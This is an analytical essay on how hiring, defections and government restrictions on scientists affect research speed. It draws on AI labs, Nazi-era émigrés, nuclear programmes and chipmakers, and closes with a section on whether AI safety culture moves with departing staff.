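Many of these moves were to Meta. Developers had received its Llama 4 model badly in spring 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg responded by recruiting about 50 leading researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere for a new superintelligence lab, according to Quartz. The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the main burst of hiring.

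Meta then caught up quickly. In September, the fourth Muse Spark ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October, a stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 56, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Alex Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026).

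Two weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index, which made Meta look weaker although it had changed nothing. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places. Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can have scored no more than that. The standard Muse Wonder scored 44, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), slightly below the 46 of Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

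Google slipped too. Argon had matched GPT-6 Astra in September and was now seven points behind it. Google and Meta may have tuned their models to the older public tests. But Artificial Analysis also added scientific research tasks, at which OpenAI's models are strong, so the drop may only reflect the change in what it measured. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, led with 57 in February and had 30 by September.

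Even by the less flattering measure, Meta took about eighteen months to go from an embarrassing release to models close behind the leaders. Muse Ember, a cheaper model Meta released in November, matched the score of Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task.

Some of the recruits soon left. Gizmodo cited a Business Insider report that at least eight people had left within about two months of the lab's launch, though some of them had worked at Meta for years. The Decoder (2025) reported that Ethan Knight left the core team, called TBD Lab, within weeks of joining, while Meta placed two others who left, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, in the larger organisation around it. By July 2026 several prized recruits had quickly gone elsewhere, some of them to OpenAI, according to Axios. These reports don't track the original 50 as a group, so the share that stayed is unknown.

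It is also unclear how much the recruits contributed to Meta's recovery, since the company was expanding its computing too. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, call that expansion the most aggressive they have ever seen. Meta expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and other AI needs. The Decoder puts the reported upper end of offers to new recruits at $300 million over four years. If all 50 recruits had received that much, they would have cost $3.75 billion a year, or about 5% of $72 billion. Some reported packages were larger, but most must have been much smaller.

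A company spending that much on chips has good reason to pay very large sums for people who can use them well, and the chips also attract researchers. So Meta's chips and its recruits probably each made the other more valuable. The earlier formula for research speed allows for this because it multiplies the two instead of adding them. Because each affects the other's value, Meta's case alone can't show how much each contributed.

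Meta's star hires may also have got in one another's way. A 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, cited by Fortune (2025), found that adding more high performers beyond a certain point made results marginally worse. In August 2025 Meta froze hiring for its AI division and divided its AI staff into four teams, with many of the newcomers in TBD Lab. The effect in the study was small and Meta's lab produced competitive models, so any interference among the hires slowed Meta slightly at most.

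### How methods spread when nobody moves

A rival can sometimes learn what a lab's researchers know without hiring them. The clearest example is reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and did not publish the training method in detail.

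| Lab | Reasoning model | Released | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | About 570 |

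The dates make the later models seem to have caught up faster than they did, because the first few were previews and weaker than o1. But R1 matched o1. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics exam for American school students, against 79.2% for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released six weeks earlier.

Hiring cannot explain much of this. Kahn and Goldman point out that Chinese startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built competitive models without competing with the American labs for the same people. DeepSeek had also begun before it saw OpenAI's result. In February 2024 it published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used to train R1.

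OpenAI gave its rivals the knowledge that the approach worked at scale. A lab that knows this can spend heavily on one line of research without fear of wasting the money. Altman wrote in December 2024 that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works, but six months later he said that copying OpenAI "basically never works". Perhaps he meant that copying can produce a similar model but not a leading company.

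In January 2025, DeepSeek made its method for training a reasoning model public by publishing a paper on R1, along with the model's weights. The basic method was surprisingly simple. The lab gave a pre-trained model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. The model learned on its own to reason at length and correct itself. DeepSeek then used R1's written answers to train six smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had made freely available.

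That last step, training one model on another's output, is called distillation. Within weeks, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had trained an open Alibaba model on 1,000 questions and the reasoning a Google model had written for each. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. The Alibaba model presumably already had most of the ability, and the examples taught it when to keep reasoning.

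AI labs try to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models. Anthropic competes with all three and has pressed for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so its account is not neutral. If it is broadly right, a rival can get in weeks, without hiring anyone away, some of what a highly paid researcher might bring.

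These routes have limits. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind the leader on the revised Intelligence Index, compared with three on the previous version. It scored 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but Kimi led all other models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Copying seems to bring a lab closer to the leaders on tasks everyone works on than on unfamiliar ones.

Meta was by far the slowest to build a successful reasoning model, although it could read DeepSeek's paper like everyone else, had plenty of chips, and had made one of the models DeepSeek used. In the summer of 2025 it hired some of the people who had built OpenAI's reasoning models, and its first successful one followed within a year. A published method may therefore not be enough for a lab that lacks experienced people to carry it out. The timing is the strongest evidence in the Meta case for learning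 by hiring, though Meta also rebuilt its management and data centres over the same months.

The timing also gives a rough idea of how long a recruit's inside knowledge stays valuable. R1 appeared a little over four months after o1-preview, close to the period assumed earlier for that value to fall to zero. But that interval starts only at the public release. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. A researcher who left OpenAI that month could have told a new employer about work that OpenAI would not show publicly for another ten months.

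## What happens when governments move, hold or restrict scientists

Companies can recruit a competitor's researchers or pay their own to wait before taking a new job, but governments can dismiss scientists, take away their passports or jail them for taking secrets to a new employer. This section starts with Nazi Germany because economists have measured both what it lost by dismissing scientists and what another country gained.

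### Germany's dismissed scientists

On 7 April 1933, two months after the Nazis took power, a new law ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent" and of political opponents. Professors were civil servants, and more than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. Austrian universities did the same after Germany annexed the country in 1938. In chemistry, the two countries dismissed 93 of their 535 professors and lecturers, or 17%.

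Nazi Germany's dismissals of scientists hit some university departments much harder than others, depending on whom they employed. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two shocks to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to take it from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. The bombed departments recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980.

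A ratio of four to one corresponds to an *a* of 0.8 in the earlier formula for research speed, twice the value assumed for an AI lab. This nearly doubles the estimated delay from losing ten researchers. But a German chemist of the 1930s could work with equipment that any university could buy. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) links the quick recovery of the bombed universities to such generic, replaceable equipment. AI chips are expensive and often scarce, so a lab would probably take longer to recover from losing them.

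The damage lasted because the departments hired worse people afterwards, as Germany had expelled many of the best candidates and gave foreigners little reason to come. Other studies by Waldinger found that the dismissals hurt doctoral students but did not make the remaining colleagues less productive, although co-authors did become less productive when a star scientist died. Unlike those departments, a frontier lab that loses ten people to a rival can still recruit from everyone else. Ukraine is closer to the German case. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) attribute most of the fall in the country's research output since the Russian invasion to the loss of people.

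In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), Moser, Voena and Waldinger measured what the United States gained from chemists dismissed in Germany. They identified 26 who went on to work in the United States, and compared the 60 technical fields in which these émigrés held American patents with 106 fields in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields.

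The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already about to boom, so Moser and colleagues repeated the calculation using the dismissed chemists' pre-1933 fields, which the chemists had not chosen with American prospects in mind. The estimate rose to 71%. It fell noticeably when they accounted for each field's existing trend, so part of the gain might have happened anyway.

The émigrés took out only about ten American patents a year at their peak, so other inventors produced nearly all of the increase. Inventors already in those fields became no more productive. The extra patents came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. The higher patenting rate lasted into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

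A famous recruit might attract newcomers to an AI lab too, but most of them would come from other labs, since AI is already well known. When resources are limited, new arrivals can also leave existing researchers worse off. Moser and colleagues cite a study in which American mathematicians published less after Soviet émigrés arrived in their fields, possibly because both groups competed for the same journal pages. Researchers at a frontier lab compete for chips, so a recruit's experiments may displace a colleague's.

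Subtracting the German loss from the American gain would not show whether the world gained overall, because Waldinger studied the whole scientific output of university departments, while Moser and colleagues counted patents in chemistry.

### What it takes to copy a bomb

Nuclear weapons programmes show how far a government can get with a rival's documents but not its people. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

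Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that the papers the Soviets had on the American bomb could not convey the tacit knowledge of the people who built it. The Soviet case doesn't isolate the effect of lacking that knowledge, because producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war also took a huge effort.

A better comparison is the second weapons laboratory that the United States opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes the failures to the designers' inexperience, though he adds that they had chosen unfamiliar designs and materials.

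Britain had documents and several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After a 1946 American law cut off cooperation, it also took longer than the Manhattan Project to build a bomb. Each of the few returning scientists had seen only part of a laboratory that employed several thousand people. A lab that hires a few members of a rival's pre-training team may likewise get only part of what the team knows.

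Dennis concludes that missing know-how slows a determined state but does not stop it. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 fully skilled nuclear weapon designers, and training one took around ten years. AI labs can probably train people faster, because a researcher can run many experiments in a year. Know-how also gets built into equipment. Copying DNA by PCR once depended on an unusually skilled technician, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Better training software could similarly make experienced AI researchers easier to replace.

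### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed, state funding for Russian science fell by 75% in three years. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so they paid these scientists to do civilian research at home. The largest programme, the International Science and Technology Center, had reached more than 12,000 scientists and engineers by 1996, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996).

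Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 12% of those with Western grants said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25% of those without. Ball took this as evidence that the grant programmes worked.

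The survey is limited evidence. Scientists who win Western grants may already prefer the West, and respondents who say they would consider moving may not do so. Russia's nuclear ministry also kept the survey team out of its institutes, where many of the people Western governments worried about worked.

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) better separates the effect of money from the kind of person who gets it. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any basic scientist in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Scientists with three papers were much like those with two, except that they were eligible for the money. The grant more than doubled the publications of those who just qualified and kept people in science.

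The $500 seems to have reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow. A further $1,000 for the teams of the most cited scientists seems to have made leaving easier, probably because it kept them productive enough to get jobs abroad later. These were basic scientists, so the results are weak evidence about bomb designers, but they suggest that money meant to hold researchers can also improve their prospects elsewhere.

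*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a GAO audit for the US Congress, examined payments to about 6,450 scientists under an Energy Department programme meant to keep former weapons scientists from contributing to proliferation. It found that more than half had never claimed any weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff, so the programme was also supporting a new generation of scientists there.

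The feared exodus never happened, although the programmes made slow progress. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, thinks governments were focused on the wrong risk. Countries that succeed in building nuclear weapons almost never recruit foreigners for any significant part of the work. They send their own scientists abroad to train and then bring them home, as South Africa did from the 1960s. Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites by 2003, while the West was paying Russians not to go to Iran.

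Dennis describes one exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist whom Iran apparently brought in to teach a specialised skill. But if would-be nuclear states mostly did not want foreign experts, keeping the experts at home cannot have slowed those states much.

### Luring Iran's scientists abroad

In 2005 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began a programme, which officials called "the Brain Drain", that was closer to commercial poaching. The agency listed dozens of Iranians according to how much their absence would slow the nuclear programme, and offered them a new life abroad, sometimes with lifetime financial support. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA has recruited Iranians to defect* (2007) reported that fewer than six well-placed people had defected in two years and that none was essential. A former official involved said Iran had replacements for the defectors, "but we did slow the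 program".

The journalist Daniel Golden describes how the CIA reached scientists whom Iran rarely let out alone. The agency secretly paid $500,000 to $2 million to stage a scientific conference in a friendly or neutral country, on a topic that suited its target, and then had to get the scientist away from his guards for a few minutes. A former intelligence officer told Golden that enough people defected to hinder Iran's weapons programme.

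Both claims of success come from people who worked on the operation, and neither includes an estimate of the delay. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Paul Pillar, another CIA veteran, was more cautious about how much difference any one person makes. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the recruiting began.

Iran kept enriching uranium. It had about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, in late 2007 and about 19,000 in 2013. It might have had more without the defections, but sanctions and sabotage also slowed the program in those years, so nobody can say how much of any delay came from lost staff.

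Israel was assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists while the CIA was trying to recruit them. According to SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran*, which discusses a *New Yorker* report, three quarters of the scientists one CIA officer approached agreed to cooperate, and the report attributes this largely to the threat of death. A company that offers only money should expect a lower acceptance rate. Iran could also punish scientists who changed their minds and returned. Shahram Amiri went to the United States in 2009 and came home the following year, and Iran executed him in 2016.

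### Qian Xuesen

The United States once pushed a leading scientist towards a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology, had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950, during the Red Scare, the government withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, it detained him and then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in September 1955, after talks in Geneva that also concerned Americans held in China.

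A year later Qian became the first head of China's missile research academy. China launched a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, tested a nuclear warhead on a missile of its own in 1966, and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Dan Kimball, who had been under secretary of the US Navy when Qian lost his clearance, later called the treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

The American programme shows no sign of having slowed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory built the first American satellite, launched in January 1958, without him.

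China's gain from Qian is harder to estimate because the Soviet Union also supplied missiles, drawings and engineers until 1960, and other American-trained engineers had returned too. Qian was probably most useful for choosing projects and training people who had never seen a rocket. He could still do both after five years away from secret work, though by then most of his knowledge of American designs was presumably out of date.

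### Americans in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. The same rule required American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States to get a licence before helping to develop or produce advanced chips at plants in China.

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, and the rule took effect within days. American toolmakers withdrew the engineers they had stationed at YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, which phones and computers use for storage. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. A year later, the department exempted most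 Americans working for companies based in the United States or allied countries.

YMTC did lose ground to the leaders, perhaps a year's worth. In November 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found one of its chips on sale with 232 layers of memory cells, ahead of its competitors' equivalents. More layers mean more storage in the same space. By early 2025 YMTC was selling chips with about 270 layers, but Samsung had been making one with 286 since spring 2024, and SK Hynix was making one with 321.

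The rule on people can explain only part of it. In December 2022 the US government also put YMTC on a blacklist that cut it off from most American technology, and the company reportedly dismissed up to a tenth of its staff. State funds and other investors then invested about $7 billion in YMTC, which must have made up for some of the damage.

AMEC, which makes tools for etching chips, is a better test of the effect of losing Americans, because its founder, Gerald Yin, and several other senior staff were US citizens. Its sales rose 91%, from 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 9.1 billion in 2024, while sales at Naura, a state-owned toolmaker that seems to have depended less on Americans, rose 103%. The small difference could have many causes, and both companies benefited because Chinese plants could no longer buy some foreign tools. A ban based on nationality also gives key staff a reason to change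 theirs, and AMEC later listed Yin as a Chinese national.

### Liang Mong-song's two moves

Liang Mong-song, the chip industry's most famous defector, moved before most of these restrictions existed. He left TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and Nvidia, in 2009 after 17 years there. He taught for a time, partly at a South Korean university linked to Samsung, until his noncompete ran out. In 2011 he joined Samsung, which was behind TSMC in making processors for other companies.

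Samsung then skipped a step and went straight to a new transistor shape for the generation it called 14 nanometres. It began mass production in early 2015, about half a year before TSMC's equivalent, and won part of Apple's next order. TSMC's chairman had already warned investors that the company would trail its main competitor in that generation in 2015 and recover in 2016. Courts in Taiwan agreed that Liang should not work for Samsung, but the final ruling came in August 2015, after the new chips had entered production, and ran only to the end of that year.

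Samsung also had its own long-running research on the new transistor, a research alliance with IBM and far more money than most competitors. Liang probably sped up the change, since he knew which approaches TSMC had tried. TSMC did not slow down for long, and the raid may have made it work faster. It put several hundred engineers on round-the-clock research shifts for the next generation and won back all of Apple's main processor orders in 2016.

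In October 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. He wrote in a 2020 letter of resignation, which he did not go through with, that his team had done more than ten years' work in three. The production dates look less dramatic:

| Chip generation | TSMC starts production | SMIC starts production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
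| 16 or 14 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | 2025, in a less dense version | 5 years |

SMIC kept its gap with TSMC steady, which was an achievement even though it did not catch up. US-based GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nanometres in 2018, and Taiwan's UMC had also stopped trying to keep up with TSMC. Both stopped mainly because of the cost, while SMIC had the backing of the Chinese state. SMIC had also begun work on 14 nanometres before Liang arrived, with help from Huawei, Qualcomm and a Belgian research institute.

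The gap widened after 7 nanometres, although Liang was still at SMIC. This was probably because the Netherlands, under American pressure, had not let ASML sell China the machines that TSMC uses to print its finest patterns. SMIC had to get similar results from older machines by repeating steps, which is slower and spoils more chips. So one unusually experienced engineer may have helped a well-funded company stay within three or four years of the leader, but he could not make up for equipment it could not buy.

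### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan has used legal restrictions to try to prevent more departures like Liang's. A Taiwanese magazine estimated in 2019 that more than 3,000 chip engineers had gone to work in mainland China, nearly a tenth of Taiwan's chip research and development engineers. In 2021 the labour ministry told recruitment websites to remove advertisements for chip jobs in China. In 2022 parliament made taking the most important technologies to China a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison. People who work on such technologies with enough government funding need permission to visit China, and this requirement can continue for three years after they leave the job.

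Chinese companies kept recruiting. In March 2025 investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa as a front to hire engineers in Taiwan. SMIC's version of a 5-nanometre process appeared later that year, so Taiwan's rules did not stop it, though it might have come sooner without them. TSMC stayed ahead of everyone even while the 3,000 were leaving, which suggests that it could replace most of them.

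South Korea relies more on companies and courts. Under a law in force since 2022, a company in a protected industry can designate key experts, agree with them on limits to working abroad after they leave, and ask the government for their travel records. Older laws already made it a crime to take protected technology out of the country.

Such protection can arrive late, as one court case shows. A memory-chip designer left SK Hynix in July 2022 with a two-year noncompete and joined Micron, its American competitor. In 2023, SK Hynix asked a Seoul court to enforce the noncompete. The court did so on 29 February 2024, when about five months of it remained, and set a fine of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed. Three days before the order, Micron had announced volume production of the stacked memory used in Nvidia's AI chips, a product in which SK Hynix led. One designer can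 hardly have been decisive, but if he helped Micron with this product, the order came too late to prevent it.

The most serious Korean allegations concern CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory for computers. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people with taking Samsung's technology to CXMT. Prosecutors said one of the ten had copied hundreds of production steps by hand, which helped CXMT become the first Chinese company to make an advanced generation of these chips, in 2023. They estimated that Samsung lost about 5 trillion won (more than $3 billion) in sales in 2024.

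If the allegation is true, CXMT needed both the people and the notes, as Livermore's experience would suggest. It also had billions in state money and a large stock of documents from Qimonda, a German memory company that went bankrupt in 2009. The prosecutors' figure measures Samsung's lost business and is not evidence that Samsung's research slowed.

### China's limits on AI researchers

China has begun to restrict its own AI staff in a similar way. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained by American officials. In March, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Semafor's account of restrictions on AI officials at Alibaba and DeepSeek suggests that the practice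 has since spread and become stricter.

The limits can also block a sale. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent startup with Chinese founders, for more than $2 billion. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities had told two of the founders not to leave the country while officials reviewed the deal. No American regulator can bar founders from leaving the country while it reviews a reverse acquihire.

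These measures target foreign labs that want to hire Chinese researchers, but none of those labs has visibly slowed. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic can recruit from one another and from the many Chinese researchers already in the United States. The limits also did not stop everyone from leaving. The leader of Alibaba's Qwen coding models went to Meta in January 2026.

There is also little sign that the limits have helped the Chinese labs. In December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models that anyone can download, but its strength probably has other sources. Chinese universities train many of the researchers, and Zegart and Johnston found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Those people might well have stayed without any rule. Published methods would have helped too, as would copying from American models, if Anthropic's accusations are right.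 American controls on chip sales have meanwhile worked against the labs, which makes any effect of the travel limits even harder to see.

Exit limits are likely to harm China's research slowly. Researchers who cannot attend conferences abroad hear less about what other labs have tried. A Chinese researcher at Google or Meta who is thinking of going home has to consider that they may need permission to leave again. The successful nuclear states Carrigan describes let their scientists train abroad and counted on them to return, and China built its missile programme partly with scientists who had trained abroad and returned. If exit limits discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming back, Beijing will lose some researchers it would otherwise have gained, even though it keeps those it already has.

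## Whether safety culture moves with people

A lab that loses researchers can recover its speed and still end up less careful than before. The lab that hires them can become more careful, but for a different reason. People who say that departing safety researchers "take the culture with them" usually assume that both labs change in these ways.

The source lab becomes less cautious if the people who leave worried more about safety than the people who stay, even if nobody who stays changes their mind. For example, if 14 of the 30 people looking for a certain kind of danger resign, only 16 are still looking for it. The hiring lab becomes more cautious only if the recruits keep their old habits and their new colleagues adopt them.

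The two effects should have different signs. If a lab loses its cautious people, it should soon shorten or skip the checks they used to run, whether they joined a rival or retired. The change should be greatest where those people could hold up a launch, because 14 resignations hardly change the average attitude in a company of a thousand. If a lab picks up habits from its recruits, it should start doing particular things, good or bad, that their old lab did and other labs don't.

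Neither trace is easy to interpret. Someone who resigns over safety usually thinks the lab has already grown careless, so carelessness afterwards may continue that trend rather than result from the departure. All the labs also respond to the same accidents, laws and competitors.

### Habits in law firms, hospitals and nuclear plants

The best evidence that people carry habits to new organisations comes from *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (Phillips, 2005), a study of Silicon Valley law firms. Founders from firms where women had long been partners were more likely to promote women to partner, while founders from firms where women had long held only junior posts were less likely to. The new firm's treatment of women resembled the old firm's more closely when the founder had been a junior lawyer there, and also when the two firms organised their work in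 similar ways.

Phillips inferred from the pattern that routines moved between firms; he did not observe any particular routine being transferred. Under his theory, founders can also copy a fault without noticing it. Some law firms offered generous family leave, which attracted women, and then held the leave against them when choosing partners. A founder who copied the policy in good faith would also have reproduced the disadvantage to women. A lab could likewise model a safety team on another lab's without giving it the power to delay a launch.

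Unlike a founder, who writes a new firm's rules, a recruit joins a firm that already has them. In *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, David Molitor (2018) followed American cardiologists who moved between regions that differed in how aggressively doctors treated heart attacks. Within a year, the movers had shifted 60 to 80% of the way from their old region's practice to the new one's, and they changed no further after that.

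If safety habits work the same way, a careful researcher who joins a careless lab will mostly adopt its habits. On an invented caution scale of 0 to 100, a recruit at 80 who joins a lab at 40 and closes 70% of the gap ends up at 52. One such recruit would hardly change the lab. Recruits will probably change a lab only if many of them join or they have the authority to set rules.

*Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment* (Bartel et al., 2014) examines how staff turnover affected patients in the nursing units of a large American hospital system. Patients did worse when an experienced nurse had left a unit or the unit was absorbing new hires. The effect was larger than the change in the nurses' experience could explain.

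Bad workplaces may both lose staff and harm patients. To separate the effect of turnover from that of the workplace, *The Impact of Nurse Turnover on Quality of Care and Mortality in Nursing Homes* (Yaa Akosa Antwi and John Bowblis, 2018) uses the local unemployment rate, because nurses quit less often when other jobs are scarce. In California, a rise of 10 percentage points in turnover increased the breaches of care standards that inspectors found by about 19%. A simple comparison of homes put the increase at only 1%.

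These studies make it likely that heavy turnover harms safety, but the nurses who quit were not necessarily the most cautious. The studies support the idea that a disrupted team makes more mistakes, which is a different problem from a team losing its most cautious members.

The American nuclear industry deliberately spreads safety habits between plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which borrows experienced staff from one plant to help inspect another. The borrowed staff then take what they have seen back to their own plants. AI labs have no such exchange, and most of the people at a lab who know how a rival tests its models were poached from that rival.

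### What Anthropic's founders took with them

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six others in 2021. They were reportedly concerned that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards (Nolan 2025).

Phillips's theory suggests that they would rebuild much of OpenAI. In one respect they did, since several had worked on GPT-3 and Anthropic also set out to train ever larger models. But they also tried to change what they had disliked. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the training of more capable models to specific safety measures, and pledged to stop if the measures fell short. This is reasonable evidence that caution can move with people, provided they are the new company's founders.

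The written policy then spread to labs that had not hired anyone from Anthropic to write one. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, three months later, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Finding similar policies at two labs is therefore poor evidence that people who changed jobs brought the policy with them.

Anthropic's policy has since weakened under the same founders. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company removed its pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Days later, OpenAI paused some of its own work, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called "a bit of a script flip". Anthropic's safeguards may have been good enough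 to make a pause unnecessary, and the company says its commitment hasn't changed. But anyone who expected the 2021 departures to divide the labs permanently into a careful one and a careless one would not have predicted these events.

Jacob Coxon spent three years on research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In his view, neither company was acting responsibly.

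Coxon is only one source and is arguing for a position, but few others have done the same kind of research at both companies. If he is right, the founders brought their beliefs to Anthropic and hired people who shared them, and competition then made the two labs behave more alike than their staff think.

Some of those hires came from OpenAI. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. It put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic and 67% for OpenAI. Some of the engineers who moved were probably drawn by Anthropic's reputation for safety and others by Claude's popularity with programmers, so the ratio doesn't measure how much caution moved with them.

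### OpenAI after the 2024 resignations

In 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's compute. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. He soon joined Anthropic, where he continued to lead alignment research.

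Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for quite some time. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" in the months before he left. By his account, the culture had declined before he resigned, much as Google's late models helped drive people out of DeepMind.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people there had been working to keep a future human-level AI from causing catastrophe, and that resignations had cut the number to 16. Several of the departing staff he named also went to Anthropic.

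OpenAI kept reorganising what remained:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dissolved Superalignment | Both leaders resigned |
| October 2024 | Dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for human-level AI | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | Dissolved the Mission Alignment team | Its seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
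| July 2026 | Put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left |

The safety researcher Rosie Campbell said that Brundage's exit had spurred her own, according to Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. Departures over safety can spread within a team, as departures to a rival can. OpenAI's preparedness work, which tests models for dangerous abilities, also changed leaders. The newsletter Obsolete reported that the head of that work had become an intern on a healthcare team, and that OpenAI had consolidated safety governance under a committee whose chair would rotate yearly. The committee's chair at the time, Sandhini Agarwal, left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Achiam also left that summer.

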